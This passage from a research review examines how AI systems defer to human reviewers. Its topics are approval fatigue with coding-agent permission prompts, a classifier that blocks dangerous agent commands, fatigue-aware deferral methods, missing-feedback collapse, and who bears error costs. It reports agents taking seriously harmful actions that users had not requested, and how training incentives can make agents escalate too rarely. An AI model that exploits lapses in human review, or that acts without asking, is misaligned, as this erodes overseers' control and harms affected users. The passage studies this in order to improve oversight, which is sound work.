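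Clinicians who receive constant automated warnings may also start dismissing them without reading them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Coding agents that ask permission before each action can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users did push back on some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent proposed.

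In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a reviewer would catch about one per 590 prompts at the early rate and one per 2,000 at the later rate.

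The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than ordinary users to be careful. The decline within sessions is more informative than the overall rate, but it may partly reflect differences between testers if those who approved commands fastest also saw the most prompts.

Many users stop reviewing a coding agent's actions altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid approval fatigue: running the agent in a sandbox, where it can do little damage, or turning off all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, and almost half of command-line users have written rules that let the agent run practically any code without asking.

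If an agent asks about every action and the person approves every request, the two together behave like an agent that never asks. This collapse to a constant policy doesn't show up in the training loss.

In August 2026, Anthropic began switching the default to a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, and this rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The comparison doesn't show how often the classifier or the testers would have stopped a harmless command.

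Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Deferring to someone who gets tired

A deferral policy can account for fatigue if it tracks how much work the person has already done. Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, bases each decision on the current image and the number of images it has deferred so far. They trained it with reinforcement learning, with limits on the total number of deferrals. The simulated experts' accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then declines towards a minimum.

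The accuracy of the experts who tired fastest fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images. With these experts, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 72.4%, compared with 67.4% for the best method that ignored fatigue. With experts whose accuracy stayed above 80%, FALCON's lead was only 0.8 percentage points.

Policies that split the work between the model and the expert beat both always deferring and never deferring when the experts tired at a normal or rapid rate. With steady experts, they did no better than the better of those two policies. This fits the worked example, where most of the damage from always deferring comes from exhausting the reviewer. A designer who tests a policy with a rested expert could therefore conclude that always deferring is best, even when a mixed policy would do better in use.

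FALCON assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the decline. Their system uses the expert's recent record, including whether the last answer it could check was right. In training, the record covers every case, but in use it covers only the cases the system defers. If the expert makes a mistake and the system stops deferring, that mistake remains the latest entry, even if the expert has since taken a break. The system might still learn from its training data how long people usually take to recover.

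### Feedback from only one side

The same gap affects any system that keeps learning after deployment. When the system answers a case itself, it gets no data on what the expert would have said, so a system that never defers learns nothing new about the expert. When it defers, it may never get feedback on whether its own answer would have been right. For a single prediction, designers can avoid this second problem by recording the system's answer before the handover and grading that answer later. This doesn't work when an agent hands over a task halfway through, because there is no finished result to grade.

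*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) makes experts' limited time a central part of its criticism of learning to defer. The standard losses require an answer from every expert on every training case. In the paper's example, a company uses a model to screen online purchases for fraud, and its analysts review about 5% of them. The analysts can't label the whole training set, and if all n members of a team review every deferred case, the team can handle only 1/n as many cases as it could with one reviewer per case.

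The answers the company does collect are also unrepresentative, because the analysts see only the purchases that were difficult for the model. Predicting the analysts' missing answers is therefore unreliable. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a company can't use the standard method to update a deferral system with data the system itself produces.

Another objection to learned deferral is that it chooses the best decision-maker for each case separately and ignores how many cases each person can take. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, that analyst gets every deferred case, when it would be better to give them only the hardest ones. Later methods address this by adding workload limits. A further objection is that a classifier specialised in the cases it keeps can't take over if the analysts become unavailable. This applies to the mixture loss of Madras and colleagues,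 but less to losses that train the classifier on every case.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of expert data needed for training by asking at most one expert about each example. The method keeps a set of deferral rules that are still plausible given the answers so far. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask if the remaining rules disagree strongly about deferring to that expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which corrects for the selection.

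DeSalvo and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. They prove that the number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples if an error-free rule exists and further conditions hold. The method assumes that the correct label of every example is known, but in fraud detection the analyst's review may be the only source of a label.

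### Does missing feedback cause collapse?

Saketos and colleagues tested a system that gets labels only when the expert reviews a query it has deferred. The system groups queries by how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and uses the labels to learn how accurate the model is in each group.

One version, called greedy, estimates the model's accuracy in each group as its average accuracy on the queries the expert has reviewed. Suppose the model is right half the time in one group, but the first few answers the expert reviews happen to be right. The estimate is then 100%, so the system stops deferring queries from that group. It receives no more labels for them, so it never corrects the estimate.

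Their own method cautiously estimates accuracy as the lowest value reasonably compatible with the reviews. At a threshold of 0.69, over 100,000 queries, a group would need nearly 40 right answers in a row before the system stopped deferring it. This causes some unnecessary reviews, but the system keeps receiving labels.

Over 100 runs with one small model on mathematics problems, the greedy version deferred between 15% and 31% of queries, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Its average regret was about 1,140, compared with about 300 for the cautious method, although the luckiest greedy runs had less regret than the cautious average. Greedy runs that deferred less had much higher regret. The greedy version's regret also grew in proportion to the number of queries, so it wasn't recovering from its early mistakes.

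These experiments show that missing feedback can permanently stop a system from deferring queries it should defer. No run collapsed completely, since each still deferred at least 15% of queries. The expert was also simulated and never wrong. If a system had only one confidence group, the same mistake would make it stop deferring altogether, but the experiments didn't test this.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes a related risk when a system has to learn to correct an expert's answers. A weather model that always forecasts too high is useful once the system has learned to subtract the error. Before then, its forecasts may not seem worth the fee, and if the system stops buying them, it can't learn the correction. The paper's method adds a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain.

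Several methods now have guarantees that rule out permanent mistakes of this kind:

| Method | What the system learns when it answers itself | How it keeps learning | Growth of regret over T cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | Nothing | Cautious estimate of its own accuracy | log T if accuracies are clear of the threshold, otherwise about √T |
| *A Query Is Not a Commitment* | The true outcome | Bonus for uncertain experts | √T × log T |
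| Dang and colleagues | Whether it was right | Random choices | T^(2/3), or √T under a further condition |

In all of these results, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve much lower regret than theirs in their setting, so some regret is unavoidable.

The random choices in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) could be hard to accept in practice. They sometimes send a person a case the system could have handled, and sometimes make the system answer a case it would otherwise have deferred. A hospital might tolerate the first but not the second.

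None of the three guarantees covers a reviewer who gets tired because of the system's deferrals. The expert in Saketos and colleagues' model is always right. Dang and colleagues' guarantee allows an expert's accuracy to change over time, but only in a pattern that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the system defers.

### Testing the review process with the agent

*READY or Not* evaluates an agent together with the people who check its work. An organisation first chooses a reliability target for the final decisions. The evaluation then involves running the agent on representative cases, finding the policy that meets the target with the least human review, and testing that policy unchanged on new cases.

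The paper applies this to 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also states its confidence, which the policy can use to decide whether a clinician should check the answer. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its audits, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Ranking the two systems by accuracy alone would miss this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

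Both shares are surprisingly large. If clinicians were always right, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would raise its average accuracy to 76%. The difference probably comes from some combination of reviewer errors, a poor confidence signal and the safety margin that a statistical test requires.

When clinicians review only finished audits, the evaluation can compare policies by replaying saved runs of the agent. This takes little effort, but it can't show whether clinicians would be less accurate reviewing 39% of audits than reviewing 30%. An organisation would have to measure that with real clinicians at the intended workload.

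### Who sets the price

The best threshold for acting, 1 − L/W, also depends on whose costs are included in the labour cost L and the error cost W. Suppose that a question takes five minutes of an employee's time, and that an error takes ten minutes of the operator's time and 110 minutes of a customer's. An operator that counts only its own time would set the threshold at 0.50. Counting the customer's time as well raises the threshold to about 0.96.

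Operators have good reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though more productive users may be more likely to adopt it. If an operator penalizes the agent during training for every question it asks but not for harm to third parties, the agent learns to escalate too rarely.

A developer who is blamed for every error but loses nothing when the agent takes up the user's time has the opposite incentive. For this developer, L is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so the agent should ask about almost everything. The developer can then say that a person approved each action, but the Claude Code figures suggest that many users would turn the prompts off or approve requests without checking them.

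Teams that share reviewers can also set the penalty for deferring too low, because each team ignores how its cases affect the reviewers' accuracy on other teams' cases. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.135 points per deferred case would correct this. A system that deferred only when the reviewer's current accuracy, minus the penalty, exceeded its own would defer 34% of cases, which is the best share. But the right penalty depends on how quickly the reviewers' accuracy falls as their workload grows. Operators could measure this by occasionally inserting cases with known answers, as the study of Claude Code testers did.
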